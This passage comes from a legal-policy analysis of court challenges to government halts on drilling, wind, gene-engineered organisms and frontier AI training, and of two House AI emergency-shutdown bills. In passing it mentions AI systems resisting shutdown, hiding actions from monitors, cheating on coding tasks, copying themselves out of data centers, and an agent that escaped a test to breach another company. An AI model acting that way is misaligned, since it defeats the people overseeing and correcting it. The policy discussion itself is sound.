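Judge Saris focused on the lack of an end date, writing that after more than ten months "no end to the Comprehensive Assessment appears to be in sight" (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*). The agencies had put no timetable in the record and offered none during the lawsuit. They later dropped their appeal without explanation, and the First Circuit dismissed it on 15 June 2026.

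The decision restored the government's duty to process applications, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Court Vacates Wind Energy Authorization Pause*. It did not require the government to approve any. A developer without a permit was therefore in much the same position as the oil companies in late 2010, when the moratorium had ended but they were still waiting for permits.

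Given the ruling, an AI agency that keeps a halt in place "pending further study" should publish a timetable. It would have a better defense than the wind agencies did, because Congress itself would have made the halt last until a finding. But that defense would be weaker if the agency could not say what studies it was doing or when it expected results.

### Revolution Wind and the December suspensions

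Wind developers did much better when they already had permits. Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, was about 80 percent complete when the Interior Department's offshore energy bureau stopped construction on 22 August 2025, citing national security. The company sued on 4 September. It had invested about $5 billion and was losing $2 million a day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*. Judge Royce Lamberth blocked the order on 22 September, 31 days after it was issued. The company said it would restart "as soon as possible", Bloomberg Government reported in *Orsted Venture Wins Court Ruling to Restart Wind Farm Work*.

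Three months after that ruling, Interior suspended five wind projects for 90 days, including Revolution Wind, citing new classified information from the military. All five developers sued, and all had injunctions by 2 February 2026. The last to win was Sunrise Wind, which was 45 percent complete and had cost $7 billion, according to JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026).

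Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026) describes several gaps the judges found in the government's reasoning. Interior did not explain what had changed after years of consultation with the military, or why construction could not continue while officials dealt with the new concerns. It was also worried about operating turbines, yet it let finished turbines keep running and stopped construction of new ones. Lamberth noted that Interior had waited a month to act after receiving the military's report, and that delay suggested the danger was not so urgent (E&E News, *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*).

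The government gave Judge Lamberth classified material to read privately before the January hearing, but it still lost. A court can therefore reject a halt despite secret evidence if the government's conduct contradicts that evidence. An AI agency would have a similar problem if it stopped a training run as an urgent threat after knowing about the evidence for weeks, or if it let an equally capable model stay in public use.

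The administration did not appeal the Revolution Wind injunction by the March deadline, possibly to protect negotiations with Democrats over a permitting bill (Storrow and Brugger, 2026, *DOJ declines to appeal injunction favoring Revolution Wind*). It also let the final deadline pass for the other projects, according to Grist. All five projects had resumed construction by then (E&E News, *Permitting talks live on as DOJ declines to appeal ruling*). Revolution Wind is now running at full capacity (Canary Media, *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational*).

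The government has since sought to reconsider permits for offshore wind projects. On 10 August 2026 a court allowed it to reconsider the construction permits for Atlantic Shores, another wind project, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*. The government has also sought to redo its approval of a project off Rhode Island, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Tests Permit Bill In Seeking Offshore Wind Redo*. An AI developer that defeats a halt could face the same tactic if it also depends on a license. The tactic may hurt a developer less once training is finished, because it would already have its model, whereas a finished wind farm can still lose money if it has to shut down.

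One wind company resumed its project without a court ruling. The government stopped Empire Wind, off New York, in April 2025 and let it resume in May, after about a month of lobbying by lawmakers and diplomats (Canary Media, *Revolution Wind's stop-work order has been lifted. What happens next?*). Revolution Wind's first lawsuit took about as long. Neither the lobbying nor the lawsuit gave lasting protection, since Interior suspended both projects again in December, along with three others.

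### The first release of an engineered microbe

Opponents of a new technology have also used courts to stop it after an agency approved it. In June 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave scientists at the University of California permission to spray a potato field with bacteria they had engineered to reduce frost damage. The test would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and other objectors sued that September under NEPA, the environmental-review law that opponents of the Large Hadron Collider later tried to use.

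Judge John Sirica blocked the experiment in May 1984. The D.C. Circuit upheld that part of the order in February 1985, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. NIH's advisers had acknowledged that wind or insects might carry some bacteria away from the field. They said few would survive, but did not examine what those few might do. The court required NIH to study the possible dispersal properly before the experiment could go ahead, but did not find that the experiment was dangerous.

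Sirica had also barred NIH from approving any other release of this kind. The D.C. Circuit reversed that part of his order because NIH had to consider each experiment on its own facts. The objectors had therefore stopped only one experiment.

The university ran its test on 29 April 1987, almost three years after Sirica's order. The lawsuit was one reason for the delay, but the Environmental Protection Agency had also begun to require its own permits, and local residents opposed the test. A private company had sprayed similar bacteria on strawberries five days earlier, and neither test caused any known harm.

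This case comes closest to the fears about frontier AI, because engineered bacteria can multiply and nobody can recall them. It also suggests how a public-interest group might win in variant B, where the agency lets a developer resume training, by finding a danger that the agency acknowledged but dismissed without analysis. One such danger is that a model could copy itself out of the developer's data center.

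The same lawsuit would be harder to win today. The D.C. Circuit ruled seven years before *Lujan* tightened the test for standing, and the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County* to defer more to agencies' environmental studies. The group in variant B could instead rely on the finding that the halt law requires.

### Engineered alfalfa

In June 2005 the Agriculture Department stopped regulating a variety of alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup. Conventional seed growers and environmental groups sued the next year, fearing that bees would carry pollen from the engineered plants to ordinary fields. In February 2007 Judge Charles Breyer held that the department should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. He then cancelled the department's decision and banned almost all new planting nationwide. Farmers who had already planted about 220,000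 acres of the crop could keep growing it under certain conditions.

Three years later, in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that the growers had standing, because they had to test their crops and take precautions against contamination. But it held, seven to one, that Breyer had gone too far. By cancelling the decision, he had already made the crop illegal to plant, so the growers did not need an injunction as well. He should also have left the department free to allow limited planting while it finished its study, such as in places far from other alfalfa fields.

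Monsanto won in the Supreme Court but still could not sell its seed for planting, because nobody had appealed the lower court's cancellation of the department's original decision. The department completed its study in December 2010 and lifted all restrictions on 27 January 2011, seven months after the Supreme Court's ruling.

If the group in variant B won, the judge could cancel the decision to lift the halt. Under *Geertson*, though, the judge ordinarily should not stop the agency from approving more limited training, such as smaller runs on an isolated network, if the halt law permitted partial exceptions.

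The way courts treated existing crops would also help a developer. Breyer let farmers keep fields that the department had lawfully allowed them to plant. In a later case about engineered sugar beets, another judge ordered growers to pull up seedlings planted under new permits. The Ninth Circuit reversed that order in 2011 because the objectors had not shown that the seedlings were likely to cause irreparable harm. A court might be similarly reluctant to make a developer delete a model that it had trained with permission.

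### The cases compared

For the five government halts in the table, the time to the first ruling and the time to resumption are both counted from the government's order. For the two engineered organisms, the time to the first ruling is counted from when the agency approved the activity, and the time to resumption from when the judge issued an injunction.

| Dispute | Who sued | Ground of the first ruling | Days to first ruling | Days until the activity resumed |
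|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Service companies | Poor reasoning | 25 | 137 to the end of the moratorium, 276 to the first new permit, about 300 to drilling |
| Gas exports, 2024 | 16 states | Conflict with the statute, and poor reasoning | 157 | 218 to the first approval, 385 to the first for a US terminal |
| General freeze on wind permits, 2025 | A coalition of states | Poor reasoning, and no end date | 322 | No clear date, since applicants still needed permits |
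| Revolution Wind, August 2025 | The developer | No adequate reasons | 31 | Soon after the ruling |
| Five wind projects, December 2025 | The developers | Unexplained change of position | 21 for the first project, 42 for the last | Soon after each ruling |
| Engineered microbe, 1983 | Activist groups | Inadequate environmental study | 350 | 1,078 |
| Engineered alfalfa, 2005 | Seed growers and activist groups | Inadequate environmental study | About 610 | About 1,400 |

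Judges effectively decided when construction of the half-built wind farms could resume. The developers already had their permits, crews and equipment, and only the stop-work order prevented them from building. Similarly, the eviction ban stopped protecting tenants as soon as the Supreme Court ruled, because landlords needed no new federal permit.

Where companies still needed an approval, the agency kept most of its control. A court could make officials consider an application, perhaps sooner, but they could still choose which ones to grant. A developer challenging a refusal (variant A) is in that weaker position, while one that defeats the halt itself (variant C) is closer to the position of the wind farms.

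The drilling case shows that a permit is not always enough to get work restarted. The operators of the 33 wells had permits too, but they expected a second moratorium within weeks, and restarting a rig is expensive. Interior also tried a second order against Revolution Wind, but it failed because the explanation was still poor and the judge ruled on it in three weeks. Salazar's second moratorium, by contrast, ended before Hornbeck could get a ruling on it.

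The two suits against engineered organisms produced the longest delays, but neither stopped the technology permanently. In both, the court found that an agency had not done enough analysis, and the activity went ahead after further government review. A group that wanted to slow frontier AI might consider a three-year delay a success. But the first rulings in these suits took 350 and about 610 days, and a developer could finish a training run long before then unless the group obtained an interim order.

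### How far the comparison holds for frontier AI

Challengers won the first ruling in every dispute in the table, which is much better than their usual record. This is partly because companies tend to sue over halts they think they can defeat, lawyers remember the cases that changed something, and halts that everyone accepts produce no court rulings.

The table leaves out halts that companies did not challenge in court, such as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and did not let it fly again until 18 November 2020. Boeing was losing billions of dollars and could afford to sue, but it worked with the agency on a fix instead. It was unlikely to persuade a judge that the aircraft was safe, and it needed the agency's approval for every future model. An AI developer might also cooperate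 rather than sue if a frontier AI halt followed a real disaster and there was strong evidence about the cause.

The sample may also miss lawsuits that ended a halt without a ruling, since officials sometimes withdraw an order because they expect to lose in court. Commerce lifted its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models a week after a customer sued, although nothing public shows that the suit was the reason. These omissions bias the table in opposite directions, but it probably still overstates how often courts end a halt.

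The statutes differ in a way that favors the AI agency. The federal law on offshore drilling calls for "expeditious and orderly development", and the Natural Gas Act favors exports. Judges relied on such language when they ruled against delay. The halt law in the worked example has the opposite purpose. A judge who took that purpose as seriously as Feldman and Cain took those of the drilling and gas laws would be inclined to leave the halt in place.

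Wind developers could also cite years of government approvals, including agreements with the military about how to avoid interference, so the government had to explain why it had changed its mind. The next frontier model has no comparable history of approvals, so an agency could usually say it was assessing the danger for the first time. A developer would have a similar argument only if the agency had already cleared the same training run.

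The possible harms are harder to compare. Another blowout would have been terrible for the Gulf, but people had seen one and knew roughly what it would do. In the wind cases, the government's own behavior made the danger look modest. No judge in the drilling, gas or wind cases had to weigh a company's losses against a serious claim that many people around the world might die. Feldman, the judge who was hardest on the drilling moratorium, did write that a suspension based on a rational reading of the evidence could outweigh the economic damage, so even he might have upheld a better-explained one.

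A short gap between orders could matter more for AI than it did for drilling. Twenty days passed between Feldman's ruling and the second moratorium, and the government could not show that any rig was about to start work. An AI developer that had saved its progress and kept its chips available could probably restart an interrupted training run within days. If the run was nearly complete when the halt began, the developer might finish it before the agency could write a better order.

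## How the wording of a halt law divides power between agency and court

When Congress writes a halt law, it can settle many of the questions that shaped the drilling, gas and wind disputes, such as how long a halt lasts and how soon an agency must answer an application. The law in the worked example settles almost none of them. Two bills before the House of Representatives settle more, but so differently that a developer might be free to resume within five months under one and stay shut down indefinitely under the other.

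### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system. The power would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

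The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down or hiding its actions from a monitor. They also include a system's unintended conduct, if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

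That last category is very broad. An AI agent that cheats on a programming task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and most frontier developers have probably had a model that did so. The Secretary could therefore find an incident at almost any of these developers and choose which company to stop.

In another way the trigger is narrow, because a warning sign is not enough. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to two events of that summer, but the bill might not have covered either. One was the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models, which rested on what users might do with them. The other was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the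 bill excludes structured testing, and that the breach began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. The department could answer that the agent had left the test by the time it broke into another company. A judge would have to decide which reading fits the statute better.

An order takes effect immediately. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and asking does not suspend the order. That is too little time to repeat a safety evaluation, but enough to correct a factual mistake, such as the Pentagon's belief that Anthropic could alter a model it had already installed. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if the Secretary does not answer, the request is denied. The company may petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, whether or not it has asked for reconsideration.

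The bill as introduced sets no standard of review, but this matters little because a later law displaces the APA's review provisions only if it does so expressly. The D.C. Circuit would apply the APA's usual tests. It could also ask whether the order was "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which gives a judge a firmer basis for review than most emergency powers do. But the company might not know the Secretary's reasons when it files its challenge, because the bill requires the Secretary to report the determination to Congress but not to explain it to the company.

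The lack of an end date or a test for lifting the order is a more serious problem for the company. The Secretary's power depends on an incident having occurred, and once one has, that condition is always met. A developer under the halt law in the worked example at least knows that it must show "adequate safeguards". Under this bill, its best argument would be that an order lasting longer than the danger is no longer proportionate. But the 60 days run from the original order, so a company raising that argument after six months would have to ask the Secretary to lift the order and then sue over the refusal. The bill leaves unclear which court would hear that suit.

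The bill also gives only the company a right to petition. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal orders on milk prices, because Congress had provided review for the firms that buy milk from farmers but not for consumers. A customer who lost access to a model would probably face the same objection. A group that wanted an order kept in place would have an even harder case, because the bill has no test for lifting an order, so the group could not easily show that the Secretary had lifted it unlawfully.

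Finally, the bill is poorly suited to stopping training. The actions it lists concern running a model and giving people access to it, and a model still in training has earned no revenue. An agency that used this power to halt a training run would risk losing in court, like the agency in variant C, which relies on an older statute that does not mention AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more detailed system in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another U.S. House bill. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, which plainly covers training. Each order would have to name a developer and its models, so halting the whole industry would take a separately justified order for each company.

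The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines it as "present or impending" and applies it to the risk, which can exist today even if the disaster is years away.

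The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger leaves no time. It then has ten days to request a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill makes no exception for classified evidence, so as written it requires more disclosure than *Ralls*, which gave a company access only to unclassified material.

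To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The order lapses after 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has gone. The Secretary must also answer a developer's application within 14 days.

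Only the federal district court in Washington can hear a challenge to a final order. The court must set a schedule within ten days of the filing, and it may cancel the order only if the order is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The losing party can appeal to the D.C. Circuit, and both courts must handle the case quickly.

The weakest part of the design is the provisional order, which no court may review until a final order exists. The bill makes an exception only for claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. The exception would not cover a company that accused the Secretary of using a valid power to punish its speech. The Secretary could therefore stop a disfavored developer for several weeks, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it before a judge. Commerce's June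 order on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 for 13.

A court might still hear such a claim if it thought the bill was less clear than *Webster v. Doe* requires. The bill also forbids a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different, so the Secretary could not repeat the tactic indefinitely.

The FRONTIER Act would also be the "exclusive means" by which any official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. This would rule out variant C in most cases. The clause might not have prevented the June export controls, because officials could have said they were acting against foreign military use. But it also covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of a catastrophic risk, so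 a judge could consider reasons the officials had not stated.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had left committee by late November. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in Energy and Commerce. Lieu wants Congress to pass the kill-switch bill before the session ends in early January. If it does not, he can reintroduce the bill from a stronger position, as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that Democrats will control. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve stricter state laws. No new text had followed, so the review provisions could still change.

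Later proposals handle court review very differently, or ignore it. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced development. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal agency was "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary does not mention courts. A developer could probably sue over whether those conditions had been met, and a judge could more easily decide whether an agency exists and has published rules than whether safeguards are adequate.

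Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier proposed a moratorium on building AI data centers that would end only when Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Under such a law, no agency would decide when work resumes, so developers would have no agency refusal to challenge in court. They could still challenge the statute itself as unconstitutional.

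Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who could order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. This criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, at least on scope and justification, but much less to the FRONTIER Act, which answers all three questions in some detail.

### The worked example under three laws

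The table shows how each law would work for a developer that the government stops on 1 March and that applies to resume training on 1 June. It assumes that both bills cover the training run and everyone uses all the time the law allows.

| | Halt law in the worked example | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's deadline to seek reconsideration or a hearing | None | 3 March | 11 March |
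| Agency's deadline to decide that request | None | 8 March, after which silence means no | 10 April |
| First day to sue over the halt | 1 March | 1 March | The day of the final order, 15 April at the latest |
| Last day to sue over the halt | Six years after it begins | 30 April | Six years after the final order, since the bill sets no shorter limit |
| When the halt ends unless the agency renews it | Never | Never | 15 April, then 14 July, then 12 October |
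| Answer due on the application of 1 June | Within a "reasonable time" | Within a "reasonable time" | 15 June |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the 1 September refusal in variant A might never happen. By 14 July the Secretary would have needed a new finding that the training run presented a material risk of catastrophe, and two inconclusive evaluations would hardly support that finding. Without other evidence of danger, the halt would lapse and the developer could resume without going to court.

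An expiry date limits the agency much less if the developer still has to prove safety. Suppose Congress added a 90-day limit to the halt law in the worked example but let the agency renew the halt whenever it could not find "adequate safeguards". The agency could renew every 90 days by citing the same two evaluations. Each renewal would give the developer a new statement of the agency's reasons to challenge, but a court would rarely finish reviewing one renewal before the next began. Judges can still hear such a case after the renewal expires, under the exception for short-lived actions that are likely to recur.

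Expiry dates also weaken the public-interest group's case in variant B, where it sues to restore a halt. If training resumes because an order has lapsed, the group has no decision to challenge, and a court would probably treat the agency's failure to renew as an unreviewable choice not to use its power. Congress could avoid this by requiring the agency to publish a reasoned decision at each expiry date, whether or not it renews the halt.

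### What silence means

Treating an agency's silence as a refusal, as the AI Kill Switch Act does for reconsideration, can help a developer. The developer can go to court once a fixed deadline passes, without having to prove that the agency has delayed unreasonably.

Congress could instead treat the agency's silence as permission. Under the drug law of 1938, a company could generally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the government acted. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly found the application for thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, to be incomplete. Each finding restarted the 60 days, which helped keep the drug off the American market. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. Under a 60-day rule, the agency in variant A would have had to act by 31 July. It would probably have refused or demanded more tests,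 because allowing a dangerous training run by accident would be worse for the agency than losing a lawsuit.

Automatic permission could also leave the group in variant B with nothing to challenge. In *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016), higher electricity charges in New England took effect automatically after the four federal energy commissioners split evenly. The D.C. Circuit held that it had no agency action to review. Congress changed the law two years later so that people could challenge such outcomes.

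The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course by setting a 14-day deadline without specifying what happens if the Secretary misses it. If the Secretary did miss it, a developer would have a much stronger claim for a court order compelling an answer than under the halt law in the worked example.

### Courts, stays and the limits of exclusion

Sending cases straight to the D.C. Circuit saves a stage of litigation, but a district court is better at finding facts. That matters most for retaliation claims, because an appeals court can usually read only the file the agency gives it, and evidence of retaliation is often outside that file, in officials' emails and public threats.

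Under the FRONTIER Act, a court may "stay" a final order only if it "determines" that the order is unlawful. Read literally, this would rule out the usual stay, which is based on a prediction about who will win, so a developer would have to wait for a ruling on the merits. This would prevent a developer from training a model under an interim order that an appeals court later overturned.

Congress has restricted courts in a similar way before. During the Second World War, a price-control law sent all challenges to one special court, barred that court from giving interim relief, and stopped people from disputing the price rules when prosecuted. The Supreme Court upheld the system in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), stressing that wartime inflation was dangerous and that merchants could still get a ruling from the special court.

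That second reason points to a problem with the FRONTIER Act. Anyone who willfully violates an emergency order could face ten years in prison, even if the order was a provisional one that no court ever had power to review. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), a case about deportation orders, the Supreme Court held that the government cannot rely on an agency's order to convict someone who had no meaningful chance of court review. A prosecution under a lapsed provisional order would probably fail for that reason.

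Congress can go further and exclude a power from the APA altogether, as it did with export controls. Such an exclusion would protect the agency in variant A from any complaint about its reasoning, but it would also protect a careless decision to lift the halt in variant B.

Congress can bar outsiders from suing more easily than it can enable them to sue. A law could let "any person" challenge a decision to lift a halt, but those plaintiffs would still need standing. Congress could help them more by requiring the agency to consider particular harms, such as the cost to states of defending their computer networks. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sue developers that break its reporting rules, but it gives them no role in emergency orders.

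### The case for strong review

Critics with little else in common want courts to check any power to stop a model, mainly because they fear favoritism. The liberal Center for American Progress accepts that the June order on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but it worries that a president could restrict one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election. It wants access to the courts, mandatory disclosure whichever legal power the government uses, and perhaps a way for Congress to override a restriction.

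Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar view days before the government moved against his company. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him as arguing that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, but with protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei has an obvious interest in such protection. The libertarian Cato Institute does not run an AI company and dislikes licensing, but in its article *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that even a formal system would be better than the present informal one, because officials would have to publish reasons that companies and scientists could contest.

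One reply is that courts are bad at detecting favoritism. They presume that officials act in good faith, and a company that depends on those officials may settle before a judge rules. A more serious difficulty is that there might be no lawsuit when an agency lifts a halt as a favor. The most likely plaintiff is a rival company still under a halt. Published reasons would help that rival, and the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish them, with some redactions, when lifting an order.

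A congressional override would be a weak check on a president who supported the restriction. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to reverse an agency's decision only by passing a bill, which the president can veto. An expiry date gives Congress more power, at least if the law also limits renewals, because the restriction then ends unless Congress extends it.

### The case for narrow review

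One argument for limiting review is speed, since a model that is attacking computer networks or copying itself could do great damage in the hours a judge needs to read the papers. Most supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue for the power to act and do not ask to keep courts out. Lieu wrote that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", and his bill provides for review. Speed is a good reason to let an order take effect before anyone reviews it, as both bills do, but not to prevent review months later, when most decisions about lifting a halt will come.

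The best argument for narrow review is that a court that wrongly ends a halt might allow the release of a model that nobody can recall. Supporters of strong review can answer that this risk justifies limits on interim orders but not on final judgments. That answer is incomplete, because a final judgment can also allow the release of a dangerous model when the agency's only mistake was a poor explanation. Agency expertise is a weaker argument for new limits on review, since judges already defer to agencies on technical predictions.

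Congress could address that problem by telling courts to leave the halt in force for 30 days while the agency responds if they find only a flaw in its reasoning, but to cancel the halt at once if the agency had no power to impose it or used it to punish a critic. The developer would still get a ruling, and the agency would get extra time only to fix its reasoning.
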